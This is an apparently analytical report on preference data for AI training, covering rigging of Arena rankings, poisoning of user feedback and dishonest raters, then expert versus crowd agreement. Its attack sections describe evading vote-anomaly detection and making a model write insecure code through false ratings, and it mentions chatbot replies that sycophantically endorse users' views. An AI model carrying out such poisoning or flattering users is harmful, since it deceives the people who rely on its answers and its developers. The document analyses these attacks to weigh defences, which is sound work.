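Min and colleagues count every contest as a vote. By that count, they estimate that this method needs more than 10,000 votes to raise a model by one place, and they found another method that can improve a model's rank with only hundreds. The two studies' headline figures, about a thousand votes and hundreds of votes, look similar but were counted differently. Counted the same way, the first method needs many times more votes than the second.

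This method needs fewer votes than the simpler one because the attacker can use every contest. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a result between any two models slightly changes the scores of others. For example, a loss for the model just above the target narrows the gap between them, even if the target wasn't in the contest. In simulations with 20,000 new votes and known model names, this method raised target models by about 10 places on average, against 4 for the simpler method. Target models rose at least five places even when they never appeared in a contest.

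In several of these tests the target started in 92nd place, so "hundreds" of votes may be too low an estimate for models near the top. Huang and colleagues found that low-ranked models needed on average 30% as many votes as high-ranked ones to move a few places, partly because they had fewer votes to begin with. Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, in which a classifier had to identify the models. The gains averaged three to five places, depending on how much the attacker knew about past votes.

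When Min and colleagues attacked a version of the ranking that used style control to correct for length, the models they targeted still rose by four places on average. One small model, Vicuna-7B, rose further than it had on the uncorrected ranking. The correction gives less weight to wins by long answers, so a false vote between two answers of similar length may count for more.

Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attacker would try to avoid detection. Both studies concern rankings, but a developer who trained a reward model on the same votes would face a different risk. The false votes would mostly train the model to give higher scores to the target's style of writing, and a few hundred among 1.7 million would probably have little effect.

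### What defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

accounts × price per account + contests × cost per contest + cost of the classifier

If Arena had no defences, an attacker would need only one account and would spend almost nothing on each contest. The main expense would be the classifier, at most $440, mostly for collecting sample answers from the models. Arena has always had some defences, so the real cost was always higher. When the study came out, the site already had bot protection, limits on how often a person could vote and a system for spotting suspicious users. It also discarded votes in which an answer revealed the model's name, and it was adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

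Limiting the number of votes per account gives less protection when new accounts are cheap. Suppose a site allows 100 contests per account. Moving a model from fifth place to fourth with the simpler method would take 180 accounts, which would cost $180 at a hypothetical price of $1 each, or $1,800 at $10 each. Tying logins to phone numbers therefore protects a site better than tying them to email addresses, which are free to create.

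Rejecting repeated prompts could make an attack far more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who needed a new classifier for each prompt would pay about $2.20 per contest. At that rate, moving from fifth place to fourth would cost about $40,000 and reaching first would cost about $450,000, which a large AI company could still afford. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it wasn't trained on, so attackers may be able to avoid this cost. A company promoting its own model could pay even less by recording the model's answers and looking for matches.

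A site can also look for users with unusual voting patterns. Huang and colleagues tested whether a user's votes were too unlikely to have come from an ordinary voter. This caught attackers who voted at random in contests without their target, but not those who followed the public ranking in those contests. The researchers then tried publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copied it would stand out. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

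Min and colleagues found that attackers could hide in much the same way. When about 20% of the votes in one of their attacks were normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past records, but even with the strictest setting, the target model gained six or seven places. This filter also discards sincere votes for underdogs, which makes it harder for an underrated model to rise.

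Huang and colleagues accept that a site could hardly stop someone rich enough to hire many real people to vote. Amazon sellers already hire people in this way. None of these defences would catch voters who behave like everyone else except when it matters. The defences are still worth having because they exclude attackers with small budgets and force the others to spend more.

### Poisoned user feedback

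An attack on training can do more harm than an attack on a ranking, because it changes the answers a model gives its users. Hillel and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could cause such a change with ratings alone. Their attacker could choose the prompts and give answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the model generated every answer.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, mostly one called Zephyr, on 2,000 pieces of feedback. The attacker supplied 10% of these, and the rest represented normal use. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack, and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack.

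Hillel and colleagues also report a 97% success rate for a different attacker who could put examples directly into the training data, which a chatbot user can't do. The result shows how much false information this kind of training can teach a model.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 pieces of feedback, as many as 40% of them false, the model reverted to its existing knowledge of the animal. The same happened with false financial news. The model gave poisoned answers only when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 pieces, and then only 16% of the time. People normally ask chatbots open questions, so these results are a better guide to the danger than the multiple-choice ones.

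Computer code was the exception. After an attack with the standard 200 false ratings, the model wrote code with a known security weakness in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. That seems plausible, and it makes the result more worrying. The insecure code worked, so a programmer might not notice the weakness. The attack also barely changed scores on a test of general knowledge, so a developer checking only for a loss of ability would miss the attack.

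More honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before any attack. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, it still did so 73% of the time, probably because the honest ratings were about other subjects and did not train the model against the falsehood. On Arena, by contrast, honest and false votes affect the same score, so the score of a model with many votes is harder to change. A large crowd therefore gives little protection on subjects that few honest users ask about.

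How far this applies to a commercial chatbot is uncertain. A company may collect millions of ratings, and an effect that survives among 10,000 may not survive at that scale. Companies can also filter ratings, limit how many they use from one person and combine them with other reward signals. The training method also matters. Most of the experiments used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. With direct preference optimisation, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to their other results, but it looks much weaker.

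### Dishonest raters

Paid labellers and experts can cheat too, and each supplies far more of the data than a member of the public. OpenAI's 40 contractors for InstructGPT ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 each, which is four times the number of false ratings in the standard experiment by Hillel and colleagues. Some of the contractors also wrote model answers, which put their own words directly into the training data. In this respect, a corrupt labeller is more like the attacker who succeeded 97% of the time than like an ordinary user.

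However, a labeller is easier to watch. The developer knows who gave each label, usually decides which prompts each person sees and can stop paying someone who cheats. The attacker in the 97% experiment faced no checks. Neither Hillel and colleagues nor the two Arena studies tested a dishonest labeller whose work others review, so their results don't show how much such a person could achieve.

Developers usually check labellers by giving some pairs to two people and seeing how often they agree. This works well against careless labellers but poorly against someone who falsifies labels on only one subject. Suppose two honest labellers agree on 75% of pairs. Someone who reverses one label in ten will agree with an honest colleague on 70%, and it takes about 300 shared pairs to distinguish that drop from chance. If the same person reverses labels only on one product, which comes up in 1% of pairs,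 agreement falls to 74.5%. Detecting that would take about 30,000 shared pairs, many times more than most labellers ever judge. A developer would do better to check agreement separately on subjects where someone could profit from a false label.

The hotel study suggests that those with less to lose are more likely to cheat. A data vendor with many customers could lose them all over one scandal, just as a hotel group could lose business at every hotel. A freelancer hired for six weeks has less to lose. Vendors therefore have good reason to police their workers, though they also have a reason to keep quiet about any cheating they find.

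Labellers with no wish to favour anyone may also save time by asking a chatbot which answer is better. Their labels may look no worse than honest ones, but the developer would be paying for human judgement and getting another model's preferences, including any bias towards long or flattering answers. Agreement checks could make this harder to detect, because two people who consult the same chatbot will agree more often than two who think for themselves. A better test is to include some pairs of answers that popular chatbots are known to judge wrongly and see which labellers make the same mistakes.

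## How expert curation works and how far experts agree

Dataset builders can catch cheats by checking whether labellers agree. They often also use these checks to choose which items to keep, so that the published labels are ones several people agreed on. NVIDIA, the chip company, has documented this process in detail for HelpSteer, a series of public datasets for training reward models.

### One item in the HelpSteer pipeline

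*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 preference pairs. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions to judge them. People who judged science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed work experience as software engineers, and a third group had to be fluent in the language they judged. People who judged the general questions, 46% of the set, needed no such qualification, so their labels are closer to carefully checked paid crowd labels than to expert-curated ones. For the first HelpSteer set, candidates took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join.

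Raters then follow long written instructions. They skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice, which removes some of the subjects where expertise matters most. They score each remaining answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They may check facts with a search engine but may not use a chatbot.

The instructions also explain how to weigh mistakes. In one example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the first answer because the user asked about the winner. If two answers are otherwise equal, NVIDIA tells raters to slightly prefer the shorter one, whereas Arena's voters tend to prefer longer answers.

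Each rater gives a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and writes a reason of 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judge each pair independently. Suppose four people judge the football answers and give −3, −2, −2 and 2, the last from someone who simply counted mistakes. NVIDIA keeps the three scores closest to one another, which drops the 2, and rounds their average, −2.33, to a final label of −2.

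NVIDIA drops the pair altogether if the three closest scores span more than two points, or if any rater marks both answers as invalid. If the average rounds to zero, the pair stays in the public data but NVIDIA doesn't train reward models on it.

The written reasons seem more useful for checking raters than for training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write a reason before choosing an answer and another to choose without writing a reason. The first scored 88.1% on RewardBench and the second scored 90.0%.

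With so many raters, each person has little influence. Three to five judgements on each of 40,476 pairs come to about 20 to 30 per person, whereas each of OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked roughly 800 sets of answers. A dishonest rater could do less damage, but a vendor also has less evidence for assessing each rater's work.

HelpSteer removes disputed cases, while other projects resolve them. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of whether AI models recognise physical dangers, two experts scored answers separately and then resolved their differences. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that operate phones, used a third expert to decide disputed cases. Both projects measured agreement on the original judgements, which is important because agreement measured after the disputes were resolved would not show how often the experts had first differed.

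### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, usually written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if they assigned labels at random, with each rater using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

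Suppose two doctors decide whether each of 100 AI answers meets a medical criterion.

| | Second doctor: met | Second doctor: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: met | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| First doctor: not met | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

They agree on 78 of 100 answers. By chance, both would say "met" 59.3% of the time (0.77 × 0.77) and "not met" 5.3% of the time (0.23 × 0.23), for a total chance agreement of 64.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.38. If both labels had been equally common, the same 78% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.56.

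Higher raw agreement can come with a lower kappa. In an experiment in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges agreed on 84% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.44, while two people agreed on 80%, with a kappa of 0.58.

NVIDIA uses a weighted kappa, which squares the distance between two scores, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. This weighting suits a scale of preference strength, but it means NVIDIA's figures aren't directly comparable with ordinary kappas.

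### Agreement among doctors and researchers

The proportions in the table are close to those in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. These are test grades rather than training labels, but the task of judging an AI's answer by a written standard is much the same.

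Harsh or lenient doctors explain little of this disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. No medical specialty clearly stood out either. Doctors also disagree about real patients. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists agreed on 75% of breast biopsies, but only 48% of those with borderline abnormalities.

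Agreement was much lower in AI safety research, where there is no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers reading each proposal. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference 53% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

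The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and could revise them. Baig and colleagues compared each person's revised preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. This was a sensible check because two people can talk each other into agreeing without becoming more accurate.

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% across all the revised preferences. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers were strongly confident in their preferences. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time.

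That estimate comes from 85 pairs, so its margin of error is at least 9 percentage points. It also applies only to cases that at least one expert found clear. For an ordinary pair of proposals, 53% is a better measure of how much these researchers agreed. The experts still did better on the benchmark than the study's best AI model, which matched 60% of the labels.

Experts can agree almost perfectly when the task is narrow. In *EmbodiSafety*, two experts checked specific points, such as whether an answer identified the source of a danger, and their kappas ranged from 0.97 to 1. The precision of the question seems to affect agreement at least as much as the raters' credentials do.

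Expert labels can be wrong even when a question has a definite right answer. Specialists wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, in which 16 official answers were wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue assumed a limit of 10 million loading cycles, although 1 million is an equally standard choice.

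The reviewers had selected questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate of 16% may not apply to the whole exam. Errors also occur outside the official answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) lists worked solutions that contradict the final answer and questions that leave out necessary assumptions. A developer who used an answer key containing wrong answers to reward a model in training would penalize some correct responses.

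### Error, unclear instructions and taste

Raters can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the questions or instructions were unclear, or because they value different things. A second look can correct a mistake, and better wording can clear up an ambiguity, but neither will settle a disagreement between someone who prefers short answers and someone who prefers long ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied these causes in two datasets. They counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this measure, raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 before NVIDIA filtered it. The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and judged why the raters had disagreed.

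| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair of responses can have several causes. Some disputes concerned whether a model should refuse a request, or how it should word a refusal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes.

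This is probably right for everyday requests, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters. When three of the researchers classified the same 100 pairs, they also disagreed about some of the causes, with kappas of about 0.59.

Whether a disagreement counts as a difference in taste or a result of unclear instructions also depends on the developer. Two raters who disagree about length have different tastes, but HelpSteer3's rule that the shorter answer wins a tie would make them agree without changing their tastes or those of the people who will use the model. High agreement may therefore show only that raters followed the rule.

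Baig and colleagues had better evidence about the causes of disagreement because they recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort them. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Confusing text or uncertainty about whether a proposal answered its question explained 11%. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

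In the largest group of disagreements, 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would work on future models. One of them may eventually turn out to be wrong, but nobody could tell which when they gave the label, so these cases don't fit neatly under error, ambiguity or taste. Such disputes are likely to be common wherever experts judge plans or forecasts.

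Doctors disagreed more often on HealthBench cases when the question was unclear than when the medical science was unsettled. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant information, but on only 13.4% of cases where the only difficulty was real medical uncertainty, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. This is plausible because two doctors can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should say so. Clearer questions would help, but most of the variation in disagreement remains unexplained, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that these categories explained only about 3% of it.

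Poorly designed labels can confuse raters even when the items are clear. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 between two human raters who classified proposed questions in astronomy. The researchers' remedy is to use fewer labels, define each by conditions a rater can check, and measure human agreement before using the labels to test anything. One rater was a non-expert and the other a professional annotation team, so a difference in skill may also have lowered agreement.

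### What dropping disputed items does

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the raters' original scores had a weighted kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. Keeping the three closest scores and removing the 10% of items with a wide spread raised the kappa to 0.843. Then removing the 22% of remaining items whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The final 7,118 pairs were about 70% of the original items.

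Removing disagreements raises measured agreement without anyone changing their mind, whatever the quality of the labels. If two people label 100 items by tossing coins and a developer keeps only the items on which the coins match, kappa is 1 even though the labels are worthless.

NVIDIA's rule is milder, but it can have a similar effect. If three people chose at random among the six possible scores, 60 of the 216 combinations (28%) would pass the rule on spread, and the weighted kappa among these would be about 0.8. NVIDIA's raters clearly weren't guessing, because 90% of their items passed. But a kappa of 0.843 after filtering is weak evidence of reliability unless the developer also publishes the original kappa and the share of items removed.

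HelpSteer3's published kappa of 0.890 was again calculated after filtering, and it is given without the figure from before filtering. Wang and colleagues attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of disputed items. Without the unfiltered kappa, readers can't tell how much each contributed, or whether raters with degrees agreed more than those without.

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students compared answers to 720 prompts. Removing the 13% of items with the largest disagreements raised the weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.43 to 0.72. For *MER 2026* (2026), a contest on recognising emotions in video, organisers collected 1,000 comparisons and kept only the 380 on which three raters agreed.

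Not all the discarded items are inherently difficult. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students also scored the same answers one at a time, and only about a quarter of the items they disputed in one format were also disputed in the other. Some disagreements probably arise because one rater was tired or careless. Others arise because people want different things, and removing those items makes the public seem more united than it is.

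NVIDIA removes disputed items because nobody can confidently say which answer raters prefer, which is a fair reason to avoid training on a firm label. Anthropic similarly argues for keeping only items that experts agree on in TASTE, because a test needs a standard for marking answers. As a result, TASTE can't measure judgement on the proposals that divide experts, where a second opinion may be most useful.

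A reward model trained on the remaining items still has to score disputed ones later. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. In *Beyond the Binary* (2024), Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues compared a reward model's predictions with estimates of how ten people would split between two answers. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding, though the sample had only 150 pairs.

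Developers can instead keep raters' disagreements in the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that different preferences are not labelling errors and that datasets should include each person's judgement, as HelpSteer2 now does. Vote-based preference optimisation converts a three-to-one split among raters into a target probability of 0.67, so the model would learn a mild preference. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, and these models were better at recognising pairs of answers on which people disagreed.

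### Cost and speed

Most independent cost figures are for ordinary paid labellers. At the bottom of the range, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one cent per comparison. Someone who took 30 seconds on each comparison would earn $1.20 an hour, which gives them little incentive to read carefully.

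Banerjee and colleagues at Georgia Tech estimate that each labelled example costs $1.30 to $1.55. They based this on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 and produced 39,000 to 45,000 examples. They also use $1.30 as the price of each HelpSteer3 example, which is almost certainly too low, because three raters would each get about 43 cents for reading two long answers, scoring both on five scales and writing reasons.

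NVIDIA doesn't report what it paid. On working conditions, it repeats Scale AI's claim that pay is fair and depends on skill and location, and Translated's claim that active raters earn at least their local minimum wage. Both vendors have an interest in looking like good employers, and neither gives a price per label. Lambert gives the example of a six-week contract for about $500,000, but the price per label is hard to work out because he doesn't include the number of comparisons.

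For real specialists, time may be a better measure of cost. In TASTE, each researcher spent 90 minutes reading 15 proposals and 60 minutes discussing them. With four researchers per proposal, the study took about 90 hours of expert time, or nearly an hour for each of the 92 final pairs. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, each label would cost almost $100, about 75 times Banerjee and colleagues' figure. This overstates the cost of a comparison alone, because the same hours also produced scores and comments on all 135 proposals.

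Even so, each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. More time might reduce misreading, but it would make each label even more expensive.

NVIDIA got much more data by using far more people. It chose the AI models for HelpSteer3 when labelling began in August 2024 and released more than 40,000 pairs the following March.

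AI judges are much cheaper than either approach. Banerjee and colleagues used AI models to generate and label pairs of answers for one to two cents per pair. In their tests of helpfulness, most of the benefit came from the first few hundred dollars' worth. Human-labelled data from HelpSteer3 did better only when they used 10,000 pairs, at an assumed cost of $13,000, and only for two of the three models they trained. Another AI model judged the results, so the comparison may favour answers that AI judges tend to rate highly. But the assumed cost of HelpSteer3 is unrealistically low, so the real price gap is even larger. Expert labels are easier to justify for work that AI models still judge poorly, such as the research proposals in TASTE.

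## Crowds and experts judged on the same items

Expert labels are worth their higher price only if experts judge better than a crowd does. The best way to find out is to show both groups the same items and check their judgements against the truth. Researchers seldom have an independent record of the truth, so most use other experts' judgements instead. That favours the experts being tested, because any mistake they share with those other experts counts as the right answer.

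### Votes per expert

Suppose an expert picks the better of two answers 90% of the time and each voter does so 60% of the time. If the voters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among about 40 of them is as accurate as the expert. The number needed falls to nine if each voter is right 70% of the time and rises to about 160 if each is right 55% of the time.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 11 votes | Majority of 41 votes | Majority of 101 votes |
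|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 60% | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| 55% | 63% | 74% | 84% |
| 45% | 37% | 26% | 16% |

The bottom row applies when a shallow feature, such as length or a confident tone, misleads voters more often than not, so more votes make the result worse.

If votes are correlated, even a huge crowd may never be as accurate as the expert. With a correlation of 0.1, a crowd of any size is no more informative than ten independent votes. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of ten independent votes is right only about 73% of the time.

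An average accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee that pooling votes will help. Suppose voters are right 75% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, where a wrong answer looks plausible. Their average accuracy is 60%, but a majority vote of 101 people would be right on nearly all of the first half and 16% of the second. That is about 58% overall, slightly worse than asking one voter. A developer therefore needs to know which questions voters tend to get wrong, as well as how often they are wrong.

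### Headlines, news articles and TikTok

On simple language tasks, a few untrained workers can replace an expert. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid Mechanical Turk workers to rate 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. To compare the workers with one expert, the researchers scored both against the average rating of the other five.

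On average, the combined ratings of four workers matched this standard as well as one expert's did. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy needed seven and surprise needed nine. For fear, even ten workers fell short of one expert. The 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total.

The workers also caught an expert mistake. In another task, they decided whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their majority vote differed from the official label on only one of 177 examples, a sentence about the Egyptian president that the experts had labelled as the head of a company. Most studies that treat expert labels as the truth would have counted this as the crowd's error.

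Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. They used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had selected, many because they seemed likely to be misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, and their average accuracy rating counted as the truth. Another 1,128 people, again from Mechanical Turk, each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines.

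The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When the workers could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight workers correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower than 0.62. Without the publisher's name, it took 12 workers to reach a correlation not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 workers and the publisher's name, the correlation was 0.66.

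Allen and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that a small, politically balanced group of laypeople can match professionals. They compared the laypeople with an average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to agree with because it contains less random error. The study also had a panel of four journalists, which allows a fairer comparison. The journalists' average correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average, which implies a correlation of about 0.70 for a single journalist. By that standard, 22 laypeople come close to matching one professional, but eight do not.

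This is still a good result for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, and ten ratings cost 90 cents. Choosing workers who scored well on political knowledge or analytical reasoning roughly halved the number needed, but did not significantly improve a large group's results. The workers were least accurate where the fact-checkers disagreed. When Allen and colleagues compared a true article with one that wasn't, a group of 26 workers rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and less than 80% of the time if they had not.

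Disagreement within the crowd can also be a sign that an expert would reject the majority's label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96% of the items where it had been unanimous, and with the majority on 72% of the items where it had split.

Crowd workers don't always do this well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers and language models with human coders on texts the coders had classified for 14 research papers. It measures only agreement, without treating anyone's answers as the truth, and uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Average agreement with the original coders was 0.20 for the crowd workers and 0.33 for the language models. A developer who wants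 cheap labels for this kind of work may therefore do better with a model than with a crowd.

All of these studies used hired workers. Allen and colleagues also assigned articles at random, so raters couldn't pick only the stories they felt strongly about. Their result is better evidence for paid crowd labels than for upvotes, which come from whoever decides to vote.

### Star ratings and product tests

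Public ratings lack that protection, and they match expert tests poorly. In *Navigating by the stars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein compared Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with test scores from the magazine Consumer Reports. According to a summary by CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe's university, the product with the higher user rating has a 57% chance of performing better, compared with 50% for guessing. Köcher and Köcher later replicated the weak match in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*

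The 57% is a weaker result than it looks beside the voters in the table, because it describes ratings already averaged across buyers, not the ratings of single buyers. Many of the averages came from too few ratings, and more buyers would fix that part of the problem. But buyers also care about things that a laboratory doesn't test, such as how a product looks, and they often can't judge what it does test. For example, a parent who gives a child's car seat five stars has probably never found out how it performs in a crash.

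The ratings also failed to predict second-hand prices, so the problem isn't limited to their low match with Consumer Reports, which has its own priorities. The study measured product ratings, not training feedback. Its closest parallel is a chatbot user who rates an answer without being able to check it.

### Health advice and emotional support

Most recent comparisons of lay and expert judges of AI concern medical answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians' ratings, which served as the standard, clearly separated the models, with ChatGPT scoring best on accuracy and lowest on potential harm. The laypeople rated all the models favourably, and they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand the more accurate and complete the physicians judged them to be. The study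 is weak evidence about patients in general because it had only ten laypeople, half of them still studying for a bachelor's degree. Still, training on ratings like theirs would give a developer little help in choosing the safer answer.

Real patients can also disagree with doctors about which answer is accurate. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, patients and physicians judged answers from doctors and ChatGPT about inflammatory bowel disease. The physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, and neither saw a difference in overall quality. The study did not check the facts separately, but the physicians are more likely to be right about accuracy.

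People can agree on which answer is better but disagree about what is wrong with the other one. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares physicians' advice on medicines with a chatbot's. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judged 70 pairs, and all three preferred the physicians' answer at least 97% of the time. Yet the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. With only one person at each level, these differences may reflect the individuals as much as their experience. The physicians' answers also seem to have been much better than the chatbot's. When two answers are closer in quality, missing an error could easily change which one an evaluator prefers.

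In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice, sometimes in the role of a friend and sometimes as a therapist. Two raters with clinical training marked replies that endorsed the user's view of events or of other people, for example by agreeing that a partner was to blame. Such endorsement is a fault that is easy to mistake for kindness. About three laypeople rated each reply for the same behaviour.

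Where both trained raters had found endorsement, the majority of laypeople found it in only 18 of 30 cases (60%), compared with 86% for comforting behaviour. With so few cases, the true rate for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters had trouble agreeing on endorsement too (kappa 0.40), so the cases on which they did agree were probably among the clearer ones.

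Endorsing the user's view is sometimes right, since some users have been treated badly. But the laypeople rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although the friend endorsed the user's view more often. Training on helpfulness ratings like these would do little to discourage endorsement. The laypeople were also reading about strangers' troubles, and someone upset about their own might notice endorsement even less.

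Expert feedback can mislead if the experts are asked the wrong question. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which has no lay judges, compares 26,804 choices clinicians made between two AI answers with clinicians' own scores for accuracy and harmlessness. It concludes that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. A developer who wants safe medical answers should therefore ask judges about safety directly, whether or not they are experts.

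Comparable tests for programming, mathematics and creative writing are hard to find. This is surprising for programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check answers, so the tests wouldn't have to rely on expert opinion.

### Arena votes on a second reading

Arena's own team tested its votes against more careful judges. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the team drew random samples of 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine. The team treated their preferences as the correct judgements. It calls the students experts, though they were careful readers more than specialists in the users' topics.

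| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters agreed with the two experts | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |

The team concludes that the votes are of decent quality. It attributes most disagreement between the experts to questions with no single right answer, and most of the additional disagreement between voters and experts to factual errors the voters overlooked.

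The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the contests were lopsided. The two experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 89% and 87% of the time. Someone who picked GPT-4-Turbo every time would have agreed with the experts more often than the voters did. The published win rates imply a kappa between voters and experts of roughly zero in the worst case and 0.4 in the best. The kappa between the two experts is about 0.5 for one opponent and 0.2 for the other. These values are approximate because ties may be counted differently in the win rates and the agreement figures.

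Overall, the voters still agreed with the experts on which model was better. They preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81% of its contests with Llama-2-13B and 76% of those with GPT-3.5-Turbo. This agreement is enough to rank models, but training depends more on the individual labels.

Surge AI reports a far worse result, having disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it re-examined. One winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Another winning answer misplaced a line in *The Wizard of Oz* that the losing answer placed correctly.

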